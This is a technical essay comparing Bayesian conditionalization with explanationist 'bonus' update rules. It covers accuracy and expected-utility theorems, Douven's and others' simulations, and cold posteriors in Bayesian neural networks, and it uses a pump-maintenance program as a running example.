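Suppose that once the symptoms appear, the pump program must choose between having the bearing replaced immediately and having it inspected first. Replacing a sound bearing wastes seven hours of work, and inspecting a worn one wastes three. Immediate replacement is better only if the probability that the bearing is worn is above 0.7. A program that conditionalizes assigns this a probability of 0.63 and orders the inspection, while one that adds the bonus of 0.135 assigns it 0.75 and orders the replacement. Given the priors and likelihoods both programs started with, the inspection wastes 1.9 hours on average and the replacement 2.6.

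Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, proved that no choice of costs could make the comparison come out the other way. His theorem concerns an agent that will learn which of several propositions is true and will then choose the action with the highest expected utility by its new credences. The agent's prior expects conditionalization to guide that choice at least as well as any other rule. ("The prior expects" is shorthand for an average over the possible states of the world, weighted by the prior credences.)

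The blog post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the proof. Let p be the agent's prior, w a state of the world and U(a, w) the utility of action a in that state. After learning E, the agent would choose a* if it conditionalized and a if it followed a rival rule.

1. By the conditionalized credences, a* is at least as good as a, because the agent picked it for having the highest expected utility. So Σ p(w | E) U(a*, w) ≥ Σ p(w | E) U(a, w).
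2. In the states where E is true, p(w | E) equals p(w)/p(E), and elsewhere it is 0. Multiplying both sides by p(E) gives Σ p(w) U(a*, w) ≥ Σ p(w) U(a, w), where the sums now cover only the states in which E is true.
3. Each state makes exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence true. Adding up the inequalities for all of them therefore counts every state once, and the totals are the prior's expected utilities for conditionalizing and for the rival rule.

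The rival rule does strictly worse if, after some evidence with a prior probability above zero, it leads to an action with lower expected utility, under the conditionalized credences, than the action conditionalization leads to. If the pump program's threshold had been 0.5 instead of 0.7, both versions would have ordered the replacement and the bonus would have done no harm.

I. J. Good had proved a special case in 1967, in which the rival rule is to ignore the evidence and keep the prior. Pettigrew extends Brown's result to an agent that learns and chooses many times and can weight each occasion however it likes. The extension requires that the agent can tell from its evidence at each time which decision it faces.

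### Scoring the credences themselves

An engineer may not know which decisions a program's credences will guide. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) therefore gave an argument that assigns value to the credences directly. If that value is accuracy, the usual measure is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the sum of squared differences between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false).

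Brown's proof also works when the action is adopting a set of credences, but one step needs an extra assumption. The proof relied on a* being the best action according to the conditionalized credences. Here, the conditionalized credences must have the lowest expected penalty, calculated using those same credences. A strictly proper score guarantees this, because the expected penalty calculated using any probability distribution is then lower for that distribution than for any other set of credences.

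The Brier score passes this test. If the probability of H1 is q and an agent's credences in H1 and H2 are x and 1 − x, its expected penalty is

2q(1 − q) + 2(x − q)²,

which is lowest when x = q. The absolute difference between credence and truth value, a natural-looking alternative, fails. With q = 2/3, a credence of 2/3 has an expected penalty of 0.889 on that score, 5/6 has 0.778 and certainty has 0.667. The explanationist would beat the conditionalizer on this score, but an agent that took it seriously would become certain of anything it thought more likely than not, without any new evidence.

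James Joyce argues for strict propriety by considering an agent that learns the objective chances. Whatever the chances are, the agent ought to adopt them as its credences. If a score made some other credences look at least as good, judged by those the agent has adopted, the agent would be free to switch to them, which it clearly isn't. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* notes that Alan Hájek has objected to this argument.

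Greaves and Wallace proved that, for any strictly proper score, the plans with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from the agent's prior, are exactly those that conditionalize.

### More accurate two times out of three

After one draw from Pettigrew's urn, with c = 0.5, the explanationist's credence in the better explanation is again 5/6 and the conditionalizer's is 2/3. The better explanation is true two times out of three.

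| Brier penalty after one draw | Better explanation true (2/3) | Better explanation false (1/3) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | 0.222 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.389 | 0.500 |

The explanationist is more accurate than the conditionalizer in two cases out of three but less accurate on average. It gains 0.167 on the conditionalizer when the better explanation is true and loses 0.5 when that explanation is false, so over three typical draws, its two gains make up for only two thirds of its loss.

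Douven found the same pattern in his computer experiments and argued that an agent may reasonably care more about being the more accurate one most of the time than about its expected accuracy. Pettigrew answered with the example of a medical treatment that has three equally likely outcomes. In two of them it relieves a condition slightly, and in the third it makes the condition much worse and adds grave complications. It would be unreasonable to give the treatment just because it helps in most cases.

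The urn example suggests a further problem with Douven's standard. A rule that jumps to certainty after one draw also beats the conditionalizer two times out of three, and it beats the explanationist equally often, although its expected penalty is 0.667. Counting wins in this example always favours the more extreme credence, so it can't support a bonus of any particular size. The standard suits a program in a contest that awards each round to the more accurate forecast, however narrow the margin, but not one used by a maintenance department, which has to pay for large errors.

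A small bonus, on the other hand, does very little harm here. At c = 0.05 the expected penalty is 0.446 instead of 0.444, because the extra penalty grows with the square of the distance from the right credence. The theorem ranks the rules but doesn't measure the differences between them, and an engineer might accept a loss of 0.002 in exchange for some other advantage.

### Worse in every state

The proofs so far use the agent's prior to evaluate plans for updating. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that on this approach, departing from conditionalization is like making a bad bet, which is unreasonable but not inconsistent, since bad bets sometimes win. Their own argument adds the penalty for the prior to the penalty for the agent's later credences. If the agent's plan doesn't conditionalize its prior, some other prior, paired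 with a plan that does conditionalize it, has a lower total penalty in every possible state, so departing from conditionalization is like accepting a sure loss of money.

In the urn example, the agent needs a credence in each of the four combinations of urn and drawn colour, and the Brier score now covers all four. By symmetry, the total score depends only on whether the drawn ball has the urn's majority colour.

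| Total penalty, before and after the draw | Majority colour drawn | Minority colour drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances, bonus of 0.5 | 0.667 | 2.333 |
| Majority colour given 0.77, conditionalization | 0.659 | 2.279 |
| Known chances, conditionalization | 0.833 | 1.833 |

The agent in the second row beats the explanationist whichever ball comes up, but its prior is one that nobody should recommend, because it gives the majority colour a probability of 0.77 when the known chance is 2/3. The agent in the third row respects the chances and has the best expected total, but it does worse than the explanationist when the majority colour comes up. So the theorem shows that the explanationist's combination of prior and plan is faulty, but not which of the two to change. Pettigrew says that Greaves and Wallace evaluate the rule from the point of view of the prior, while he and Briggs evaluate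 the prior and the rule together. An agent could satisfy Briggs and Pettigrew's argument by keeping the explanationist's posteriors and adopting Douven's unusual prior, and the only objection to it would then be that it violates the Principal Principle.

When Pettigrew and Briggs first published the theorem, they mistakenly claimed that no alternative could even weakly dominate a conditionalizing plan, that is, do at least as well in every state and better in some. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gave a counterexample with three states, in which the agent's prior credence in the first state is 0. Conditionalization doesn't constrain what an agent should believe after learning something to which it gave a credence of 0. A plan to become certain of the second state after learning that the first is actual therefore counts as conditionalizing. A plan to become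 certain of the first state instead does better in that state and equally well in the other two.

Nielsen replaced the false claim with a slightly weaker one and gave simpler proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) now reports the weaker claim, that no alternative does strictly better than a conditionalizing plan in every state. The argument against the bonus still holds, since Nielsen confirmed that for any plan that fails to conditionalize, some alternative strictly beats it. But zero credences are common in programs. If the pump program gives a reading no chance of occurring and the reading then occurs, none of these theorems determines what it should believe.

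### Expected accuracy and actual accuracy

Douven objects that people care about how useful or accurate their credences actually are, not how useful or accurate they expected them to be. Pettigrew agrees about the goal. When he has a headache, he wants less actual pain, but he doesn't know which painkiller will work, so he chooses the one with the lowest expected pain. Someone who knows more than their prior contains can find a rule that beats conditionalizing from that prior. If you know that the urn has two violet balls, you can set your credence in H1 to 1 and ignore every draw. Pettigrew advises putting that knowledge into the prior and then conditionalizing.

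Douven also objects that "minimizing inaccuracy" is ambiguous. It could mean that every update should have the lowest expected inaccuracy, or that an agent should aim for accurate credences in the long run, even if some updates along the way are worse. Which goal an agent should have depends on its purpose, since a program that must decide soon gains little from credences that become accurate much later. Pettigrew replies with a version of Greaves and Wallace's theorem that adds up accuracy over an agent's whole life. Even if the agent puts nearly all the weight on the next few days or on the distant future, conditionalization's expected accuracy, calculated from the agent's prior, is at least as high as any rival's. The dominance theorem also has a version that adds up accuracy over a lifetime.

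Douven's observation that credences affect what a researcher investigates next is a harder case for Pettigrew. A bonus for the best explanation might lead her to run a different experiment and eventually to form more accurate beliefs. Pettigrew answers that Brown's theorem already covers this, with the possible experiments as the actions and later accuracy as the utility. That works for a single choice between research plans. But his longitudinal theorem assigns each state a fixed series of evidence, whichever rule the agent follows, so it doesn't directly cover an agent whose early choices determine what it sees later. The argument applies again if the agent chooses a whole plan of investigation at once, though that requires a much larger calculation.

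Other critics question the score. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that only accuracy makes credences epistemically valuable. *Accuracy, Conditionalization, and Probabilism* (2021) argues that a measure of inaccuracy must meet a further constraint on how it behaves over time. It claims that, given this constraint, some measures in the literature support conditionalization and others support the probability axioms, but none supports both. This is a serious problem for philosophers who want to derive every norm from accuracy, but it matters less to an engineer who has practical reasons for wanting a program's Brier penalty to be low, or who relies on Brown's theorem and doesn't score credences.

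### What a designed agent can satisfy

Pettigrew and Briggs observe that Greaves and Wallace's theorem supports *planning* to conditionalize. Once the evidence has arrived, the prior is out of date, and it isn't obvious why an agent should still use it. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed in 2010 that the agent should then choose the credences with the highest expected accuracy under its prior, averaging over only the states in which the evidence is true. With a strictly proper score, this also leads to conditionalization. Pettigrew had given up on the argument but defends it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The gap between planning and doing hardly arises for a program with a fixed update rule, which carries out its plan anyway, so relying on the prior is easier to accept for a program than for a person.

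A designer can also build an agent to maximize expected utility, though some decision theorists would let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow adapted Greaves and Wallace's argument to such risk-sensitive agents, changing the notion of a proper score to match, and found that it then supports a plan other than conditionalization. Pettigrew points out that the usual risk-sensitive rules still reject any option that is worse than another in every state. The dominance theorem therefore applies to a risk-averse program if it keeps an ordinary strictly proper score.

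The proofs also assume that the agent will learn exactly one proposition from a list known in advance, no two of which can be true together. Suppose that exactly one of three parts has failed, the bearing, the filter or the power supply, and that they are equally probable. A technician tests the bearing and the filter and reports one that is sound, choosing at random if both are. She reports that the filter is sound. If the program conditionalizes on "the filter is sound", it gives the bearing and the power supply a probability of 1/2 each. But "the filter is sound" and "the bearing is sound" can both be true, so these propositions don't form the required kind of list. Schoenfield (2017) examined what Greaves and Wallace's argument presupposes about learning and showed that, in general, an agent maximizes expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the fact that it *received* the evidence. Here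 that fact is "the technician reported the filter", which was certain if the bearing had failed and only 50% probable if the power supply had, so conditionalizing on it gives the bearing a probability of 2/3.

Dmitri Gallow worries that some agents can't carry out Schoenfield's plan because they can't tell exactly what evidence they received. A program that logs its inputs usually can, provided its engineer has modelled how those inputs come about. Pettigrew (2020) credits Rescorla with noticing that the standard arguments also assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true. Pettigrew extends the dominance argument to do without this assumption. The engineer can avoid much of the trouble with false evidence by having the program log "the gauge reads 95 degrees" instead of "the motor is at 95 degrees", since a broken gauge makes only the second false.

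All these theorems compare the credences that the rules produce and leave out the computation needed to produce them, so they don't show what a program should do when it can't calculate the exact posterior in time.

### When the prior or the model is wrong

A program can meet all these assumptions and still do badly, because the theorems calculate expected performance using the program's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. The pump program starts with a prior of 0.3 for a worn bearing. If worn bearings in fact cause 43% of such faults, they cause about 75% of those with these symptoms, which is the probability that the program with the bonus assigns. Its average Brier penalty is then 0.375, against 0.403 for the program that conditionalizes. If worn bearings cause only 20% of such faults, they cause half of those with these symptoms, and the average penalty is 0.535 with conditionalization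 and 0.625 with the bonus.

A bonus can correct a bad prior, but only if it shifts credences in the direction opposite to the prior's error. An engineer who knows the direction of the error can change the prior itself. If she can't, perhaps because the program's supplier doesn't allow it, adding a bonus may be her best option. Pettigrew and Briggs similarly say that an agent stuck with an unreasonable attitude may sometimes do better to be inconsistent than to bring its other attitudes into line. The bonus would still count as a mistake when judged by the program's own prior, but the engineer should judge it by her own credences, which include what she knows about the program's faults.

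Wrong likelihoods have the same effect. If the program underrates how strongly the symptoms point to the bearing, a bonus for the bearing compensates. If it treats two readings from one sensor as independent, it may already be too confident in the bearing, and the bonus increases that overconfidence.

The dominance theorem gives no extra protection, since "every possible state" means every state the program has represented. If the power supply has failed, both of the program's hypotheses are false, and the penalties are again 0.535 without the bonus and 0.625 with it. The bonus raises the penalty here because it moves credence towards a hypothesis that already had more. Giving the bonus to the other hypothesis could have lowered the penalty, though the program would still have had no credence in the real cause.

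## What simulations of the two rules show

Douven accepts that conditionalization is on average slightly more accurate than the explanationist rule. His main argument for the bonus, based on simulated coin tosses, is that it usually leads an agent to the truth sooner. The coin has one of eleven biases, with a probability of heads of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each agent starts with equal credence in all of them. For each bias, Douven simulated 1,000 runs of 500 tosses. One agent conditionalized after every toss. The other used the explanationist rule with c = 0.05 and gave the bonus to the bias closest to the frequency of heads so far. Douven recorded the toss at which each agent's credence in the true bias first rose above 0.9, and the toss after which it stayed above 0.9.

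The explanationist was usually faster by both measures. It was most likely to cross the threshold around the 100th toss, whatever the bias, while for most biases the conditionalizer was most likely to cross it well after that. The difference was statistically significant for every bias tested except 0.1.

The explanationist's Brier penalty, averaged over the 500 tosses, was higher than the conditionalizer's for most biases, but never significantly so. The test shows only that the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, not that the rules are equally accurate. The simulation used every bias equally often, as the agents' prior assumed, so the theorems about expected accuracy imply that the explanationist's expected penalty, averaged over all eleven biases, can't be lower than the conditionalizer's.

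The coin that always lands heads shows where the extra speed comes from, because every run is the same and the credences are easy to calculate.

| Heads in a row | Credence in "always heads", conditionalization | Credence in "always heads", bonus of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Douven reports that the conditionalizer passes 0.9 after 23 tosses and the explanationist after 14. Calculating directly from the formulas gives 22 and 12, so the comparison is much the same.

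After 12 heads, the two agents have seen the same tosses and favour the same hypothesis, that the coin always lands heads. If the eleven biases are equally common, 73% of the coins that produce such a run always land heads, and another 21% have a bias of 0.9. The explanationist's credence of 0.91 is therefore too high, which is why it announces its answer ten tosses before the conditionalizer. A conditionalizer that announced at a credence of 0.73 would do so at the same toss as the explanationist, and would correctly put its chance of being wrong at about one in four.

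With less extreme coins, the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis at first. Douven calculates that this happens about 75% of the time after ten tosses of a fair coin, because only a quarter of such runs have exactly five heads. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, it happens about 17% of the time after 100 tosses and less than 0.01% of the time after 1,000. So the trade-off between speed and accuracy matters most when an agent has little evidence, which is also when speed is most valuable.

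Pettigrew doubts that the most likely time of crossing the threshold is worth measuring. He imagines an agent that keeps its beliefs unchanged for the first nine draws from an urn of ten balls. After the tenth, it becomes certain that the number of violet balls in the urn equals the number of violet draws, and it never changes its mind again. If this agent ever gets the right answer, it does so at the tenth draw, so it beats both of Douven's agents on this measure, even though it is wrong three times out of four when half the balls are violet.

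### Doctors who must be 90% sure

Douven agrees that speed and accuracy can't be weighed against each other in the abstract, and he built a second simulation in which both affect whether patients live. Patients arrive at an intensive care unit with an unknown condition, represented by a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That number is the probability that any given test is positive, and one test result comes in per unit of time. The doctor's problem is therefore the same as identifying the coin, except that the patient's risk of death rises while the doctor waits. She treats the patient as soon as her credence in one hypothesis passes 0.9. The right treatment lowers the risk of death and a wrong one raises it. If she doesn't reach that threshold within 100 units of time, the patient goes untreated.

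Each simulation began with 200 doctors, 50 for each of four rules: conditionalization, the fixed bonus, and the proportional rules based on Good's and Popper's measures. Each doctor who used a bonus got a random value of c between 0 and 0.25. Every doctor treated 100 patients and was scored on their average chance of survival. The higher-scoring half of the doctors went on to the next generation, along with one copy of each. Douven ran this for 100 generations and repeated the simulation 100 times.

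No conditionalizers were left in the final generation of any simulation. Doctors with the fixed bonus were the most common survivors, with an average bonus of about 0.010. Their patients had a 0.873 chance of survival, against 0.872 for Popper's rule and 0.871 for Good's, which Douven works out as 14 and 24 extra lives per 10,000 patients. At the start, however, doctors with the fixed bonus did worst, because their bonuses averaged about 0.125. In some simulations they died out before the conditionalizers did. When they survived, it was because selection quickly removed the large bonuses.

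This is consistent with Brown's theorem that conditionalization is expected to guide choices best, because the theorem is about agents that maximize expected utility. Douven's doctors can't do that, since they must treat once their probability for a diagnosis reaches 0.9, however ill the patient is.

Douven illustrates the effects of treatment with a case in which the right treatment halves the risk of death and a wrong one moves it halfway to certainty. If the risk is now 40%, the right treatment lowers it to 20% and a wrong one raises it to 70%. Treating a patient with a credence of q in the diagnosis then leaves an expected risk of

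0.2q + 0.7(1 − q),

which is below 40% once q is above 0.6. More generally, if no further results were coming and the risk would otherwise stay at p, the doctor should treat once her credence exceeded 1 − p. A threshold of 0.9 would be right for a patient with a 10% risk and much too cautious for one with a 40% risk. Further results are coming, so it may pay to wait, but how long depends on how fast the risk is rising.

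A bonus makes the doctor treat sooner, so it partly corrects a threshold that is too high. For a patient whose tests are all positive, a bonus of 0.01 brings treatment forward from the 22nd result to the 19th. A conditionalizer with a threshold of 0.86 would also treat at the 19th. Douven let the bonus evolve but not the threshold, so only the explanationists could adjust how soon they acted.

Suppose instead that a conditionalizing doctor knew how the patient's risk would develop and could choose when to treat. She would see the same results as an explanationist colleague, so she could always copy the colleague's decision. She would decide differently only when she expected to do better, and on average she would do better, because the simulation draws its patients from the distribution her prior assumes.

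Douven defends the 0.9 threshold by citing studies which found that physicians treat when the probability of disease passes some threshold. But as he notes, the model that fitted best related the threshold to the expected utility of treatment, which implies different thresholds for different patients. He also suggests that the treatment might have long-term side effects that make 0.9 exactly the right threshold. In that case, the doctors' scores in the simulation should have included side effects, but they counted only survival.

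His stated aim was only to refute the claim that everyone should always conditionalize, and for that he needed just one situation in which someone does better with another rule. He says he tried many variations and found none where the conditionalizers won. When he changed the shape of the mortality curves, Popper's rule came first and the fixed bonus second. These results are useful to an engineer whose program has a threshold she can't change, perhaps because a regulator set it. An engineer who can change the threshold should change it rather than add a bonus, because a bonus also distorts every other decision that uses the same credences.

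Pettigrew makes the same criticism of a game that Douven uses to compare the rules. A Bayesian and an explanationist watch draws from an urn of ten balls, and each raises a hand whenever their credence in some hypothesis is above 0.9. In Pettigrew's simplified version, a player with a raised hand gains a point if the hypothesis is true and loses one if it is false. Pettigrew wouldn't be surprised if the explanationist usually won. But raising a hand has a positive expected score whenever the player's credence is above 0.5, so a Bayesian who could choose the threshold would set it at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

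The table of coin tosses also describes this game if "heads" means a violet ball and all ten balls are violet. Under the 0.9 rule, the explanationist raises a hand at the 12th draw and the Bayesian at the 22nd. A Bayesian who plays to maximize expected score raises a hand at the sixth draw. An explanationist who plays the same way raises a hand at the third, when its credence is 0.51 but the correct probability is 0.33. If all eleven urns are equally common, raising a hand then loses a third of a point on average.

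In Douven's actual game, a wrong call can also give the opponent a point, so each player must consider what the other is likely to do. Pettigrew's criticism still holds, because neither player would choose a threshold of 0.9.

### Groups that average their credences

Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, tested the bonus differently. As Pettigrew describes the simulation, each member of a group has their own urn, all with the same contents. In each round, the members draw some balls and update on them, either by conditionalization or with a bonus. They then learn one another's credences, and each member adopts the average of their own credences and those of everyone whose credences are close enough to theirs. Douven and Wenmackers tried bonuses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with eleven thresholds for closeness.

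The explanationist groups did better than Douven's individual agents had. One combination of bonus and closeness produced a lower final Brier penalty than conditionalization with any closeness setting, for every urn except the four with the most extreme contents. Douven and Wenmackers concluded that conditionalization loses its accuracy advantage once agents take their neighbours' credences into account.

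Pettigrew objects that none of these groups really conditionalizes. The "Bayesian" members conditionalize on their own draws but use a different rule, averaging, to respond to their neighbours' credences. Averaging can be a sensible way to summarize a committee's opinion in a single number, but for a member of the group, the others' credences are evidence about what they drew.

Agents who average their credences can end up treating two independent observations as if they were one. Suppose two agents each have one of Pettigrew's three-ball urns, both urns have the same contents, and each agent draws a violet ball. Each agent now has a credence of 2/3 in H1 (mostly violet), so their average is also 2/3. But two violet balls are four times as probable under H1 as under H2, so the correct credence is 4/5.

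A bonus can make up for this. With c = 1/3, each agent's credence in H1 is 4/5 after a violet ball and 1/5 after a green one. The average is then 4/5 if both draw violet, 1/5 if both draw green, and 1/2 if they draw different colours. Conditionalizing on both draws would give exactly these credences. The bonus makes each agent overconfident by just enough to offset the averaging. Larger groups would need a different correction, but the example shows how a bonus could win in Douven and Wenmackers's simulation without being a better response to evidence.

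Pettigrew concedes that working out what everyone else must have drawn would be tedious. He recommends geometric pooling as a shortcut, based on a theorem by Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart. The agent multiplies the n credences in each possible world instead of averaging them, takes the nth root, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If everyone began with the same prior and conditionalized, the pooled credences equal the shared prior conditionalized on all the evidence.

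The shortcut works only if the "worlds" are detailed enough to specify what each agent drew. If the two agents pool only their credences in H1 and H2, they get 2/3 again, because the geometric mean of two equal numbers is that number. To get 4/5, each agent needs credences in worlds such as "H1 is true, the first agent drew violet and the second drew green". The first agent gives a credence of 0 to every world in which it drew green, and the second does the same for its own draw. Multiplying the credences then eliminates every world except those in which both balls are violet, and among those worlds H1 is four times as probable as H2.

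Douven and Wenmackers's agents exchange only their credences about the urns, so they can't pool in this way without sharing more information. A simpler method works in the first round. Because the priors are equal and the draws are independent given the contents of the urns, an agent can multiply everyone's credences in each hypothesis and rescale, without taking a root. Two credences of 2/3 then give 4/5. In later rounds, the agents must also divide out what their credences already have in common, or they will count old draws again.

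### Coins in a dark room

An agent that isn't sure what it has observed can't simply conditionalize on it. Richard Jeffrey proposed that such an agent should work out its posterior for each thing it might have observed, then average these posteriors, weighted by its credence in each observation. This is Jeffrey conditionalization. If a glimpse of a coin leaves the agent 80% sure that it landed heads, the rule is

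new credence in H = 0.8 × p(H | heads) + 0.2 × p(H | tails).

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, Trpin and Pellert added a bonus of 0.1 for the best explanation to both parts of this formula. They compared the two rules on the same eleven biases, with a magician tossing the coin in poor light. The agents were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% sure of the outcome of every toss, or their certainty varied randomly from toss to toss. Each of the 55,000 runs lasted at most 1,500 tosses.

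| First hypothesis to pass a credence of 0.95 | Jeffrey conditionalization | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The true one | 16% | 49% |
| A false one | 24% | 30% |
| None | 60% | 20% |

When Trpin and Pellert ignored wrong answers and let the agents carry on, the agent with the bonus eventually gave the true bias a probability above 0.95 in 75% of the runs, while the other agent did so in 17%. Between the 100th toss and the 1,000th, the average Brier penalty fell from 0.35 to 0.02 with the bonus and rose from 0.77 to 1.06 without it.

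The Jeffrey conditionalizer's penalty of 1.06 suggests a problem with the set-up. An agent that ignored every toss and kept its equal priors would have done better, with a penalty of 0.91.

Trpin and Pellert explain how this happens. Suppose the coin always lands heads and the agent is 80% sure that each toss landed heads. After about 15 tosses, its credences in the possible biases give heads a probability of about 0.8. From then on, being 80% sure of heads no longer changes those credences, so the agent stops learning with a credence of only about 0.3 in the true bias. That credence could never exceed 0.8, because the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads has a probability of 0 if the toss landed tails.

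But if an agent in that room has seen what looked like heads a hundred times running, it already expects heads, so another glimpse of heads should leave it more than 80% sure of the latest toss. Jeffrey's rule requires the agent's final credence in heads, after it has combined the glimpse with what it already believed. Trpin and Pellert instead set that credence by the level of lighting alone, so the agent ignores what it has learned about the coin every time it looks.

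The bonus is also based on better information. The outcome that seems more likely to the agents is always the actual one, however dim the room. Trpin and Pellert award the bonus by counting these more likely outcomes, so the explanationist's count of heads is always exactly right, which is why the explanationist's accuracy hardly changed with the lighting. If glimpses in 80% light were wrong 20% of the time, a coin that always lands heads would look like one with a bias of 0.8, and the bonus would tend to go to that hypothesis.

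An ordinary conditionalizer can deal with poor light by updating on the glimpse instead of the toss. It calculates the probability of *seeming* to see heads under each bias, given how often such glimpses are right. In this simulation the glimpses were always right, so an agent that knew this could have treated every toss as clearly seen. The simulation therefore compares the bonus with a poor use of Jeffrey's rule, and doesn't show that agents need a bonus when evidence is uncertain.

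Trpin and Pellert also tested the rules with unequal priors. The magician picked from 100 coins, of which 50 were fair, 21 had a bias of 0.4, 21 had a bias of 0.6, and one had each of the other biases. The agents knew these numbers. This time Jeffrey conditionalization was more accurate at first, with a penalty of 0.48 after 100 tosses, compared with 0.54 for the explanationist rule. By the 250th toss the explanationist rule was more accurate, with a penalty of 0.20 compared with 0.39. But by then it had given a false hypothesis a probability above 0.95 in 47% of the runs, compared with 3% for Jeffrey conditionalization. Trpin and Pellert advise against their rule when an agent can update only a few times.

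### Which explanation finds the truth in a market

Most simulations so far reward the best explanation of a frequency, where there is little doubt about which explanation is best. David Glass (2012) compared different scores for explanations in *Inference to the Best Explanation: Does It Track Truth?* He found that an agent that chose the hypothesis with the highest overlap coherence identified the true one almost as often as an agent that chose the most probable one. If the simulation draws the true hypothesis from the agent's prior and the evidence from its likelihoods, no method can be right more often than choosing the most probable hypothesis. Another score could do better only if the agent's probabilities were wrong, and Glass also considered uncertain priors.

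Glass (2018), in *An Evaluation of Probabilistic Approaches to Inference to the Best Explanation*, favoured another score, product coherence, which is the likelihood multiplied by the posterior. According to De Pretis and colleagues, he found it did much better than the likelihood in almost all cases, and better than overlap coherence in large samples.

De Pretis and colleagues tested these scores on a standard model of an asset market, in which simulated traders switch between four strategies. Each strategy has two numbers that set how strongly the trader follows trends and how biased the trader's forecasts are. The researchers fixed the numbers for three strategies and had the agent infer the fourth strategy's numbers from the resulting prices. Each number could take 17 values between 0.1 and 0.9, which made 289 hypotheses, and the agent gave them equal priors. To estimate the likelihoods,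 the researchers ran the model 10,000 times for each hypothesis, with 200 steps per run, and reduced each price series to two summary statistics.

The simulations turned each score into credences in two ways. The first rescaled the scores to sum to 1. The second added each hypothesis's score to its prior times its likelihood before rescaling, which gave every hypothesis a bonus without requiring a choice of value for c. With equal priors, the likelihood and Good's score without its logarithm both reproduce conditionalization, so the remaining scores were product coherence, overlap coherence and the likelihood ratio (the likelihood of a hypothesis divided by that of its negation). The two methods gave similar results because a prior of 1/289 makes the prior times the likelihood very small.

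De Pretis and colleagues also measured performance in two ways. The first was the distance between the agent's credences and the truth, which is the square root of the Brier penalty. The second was the distance between the agent's forecasts of the market and the forecasts that follow from the true hypothesis. Using both measures with two versions of the market and five true hypotheses made 20 comparisons. Credences based on product coherence alone came first in 15 and conditionalization in three. The likelihood ratio and the mixture of product coherence with the Bayesian term came first in one each.

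The margins were often small on the first measure. With both unknown numbers at 0.25 in the first market, conditionalization's distance from the truth was 0.974 and product coherence's was 0.964, while an agent that had learned nothing would score 0.998. The forecasts differed more. In one case in the second market, product coherence reduced the error from 0.177 to 0.113. In each case, every method gave its highest credence to the same hypothesis, so an agent that adopted the most probable hypothesis would have done equally well with any of them. That hypothesis was true only when both unknown numbers were 0.75.

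Some of the published figures can't be right. For the case in which both numbers are 0.5, De Pretis and colleagues report that conditionalization had a distance of 1.39 from the truth in the first market and that its highest credence in any hypothesis was 3.5%. If no credence exceeds 3.5%, the distance can't exceed about 1.02. The figures for the second market have the same discrepancy, so it is uncertain which rule won either comparison.

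The design also favours bold methods. The theorems concern an average over hypotheses drawn from the prior and evidence drawn from the likelihoods. De Pretis and colleagues instead picked five of the 289 hypotheses by hand. For each, they showed the agents only the outcome that the hypothesis made most probable, so the agents never saw an unlucky sample.

The same procedure would make any bonus look good in Pettigrew's urn, because the agent would always see the majority colour and never the third of draws in which a bonus reduces accuracy. The results are compatible with the theorems. Testing average accuracy would require many randomly drawn hypotheses, with random evidence for each.

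### Counting the evidence more than once

In this market, with equal priors, the product coherence credences that won 15 of the 20 comparisons are those of an agent that conditionalizes on the same evidence twice. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so multiplying it by the likelihood again makes it proportional to the prior times the likelihood squared.

Good's rule does something similar on a smaller scale. Write L for the likelihood p(E | H). The new credence in H is proportional to

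p(H) × L × [1 + c × ln(L / p(E))].

For any small number x, 1 + x is close to eˣ. If c is small enough, the bracket is therefore close to

e^(c × ln(L / p(E))) = (L / p(E))ᶜ.

The factor p(E)ᶜ is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when the agent rescales, which leaves

p(H) × L^(1 + c).

For small c, Good's rule is close to conditionalization with the likelihood raised to the power 1 + c. At c = 0.05, an agent that has seen 100 tosses has roughly the credences that a conditionalizer would have after 105 tosses in the same proportions. After one violet ball from Pettigrew's urn, both formulas give H1 a credence of 0.674 at c = 0.05. They differ only slightly even at c = 0.5, where Good's rule gives 0.742 and the power formula gives 0.739. The approximation fails for hypotheses that make the evidence extremely improbable, where Good's rule can produce negative credences and the power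 formula cannot.

When L is close to p(E), Popper's measure is about half of ln(L / p(E)), so his rule raises the likelihood to a power of about 1 + c/2. It should therefore need about twice the bonus that Good's rule needs to have the same effect. In Douven's intensive care unit, the surviving users of Popper's rule had an average bonus of 0.227 and the users of Good's rule had 0.117, which give powers of about 1.11 and 1.12. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the average for Good's rule had barely moved from its starting value of 0.125.

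Machine learning researchers independently found that such powers can be beneficial. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its possible weights and averages their predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that raising the posterior to a power above 1 before averaging often improved these networks' predictions. This concentrates the distribution on the weights that were already most probable. They called the result a cold posterior, because the power is 1/T, where T is a "temperature" below 1. A cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to this power, but a flat prior stays flat.

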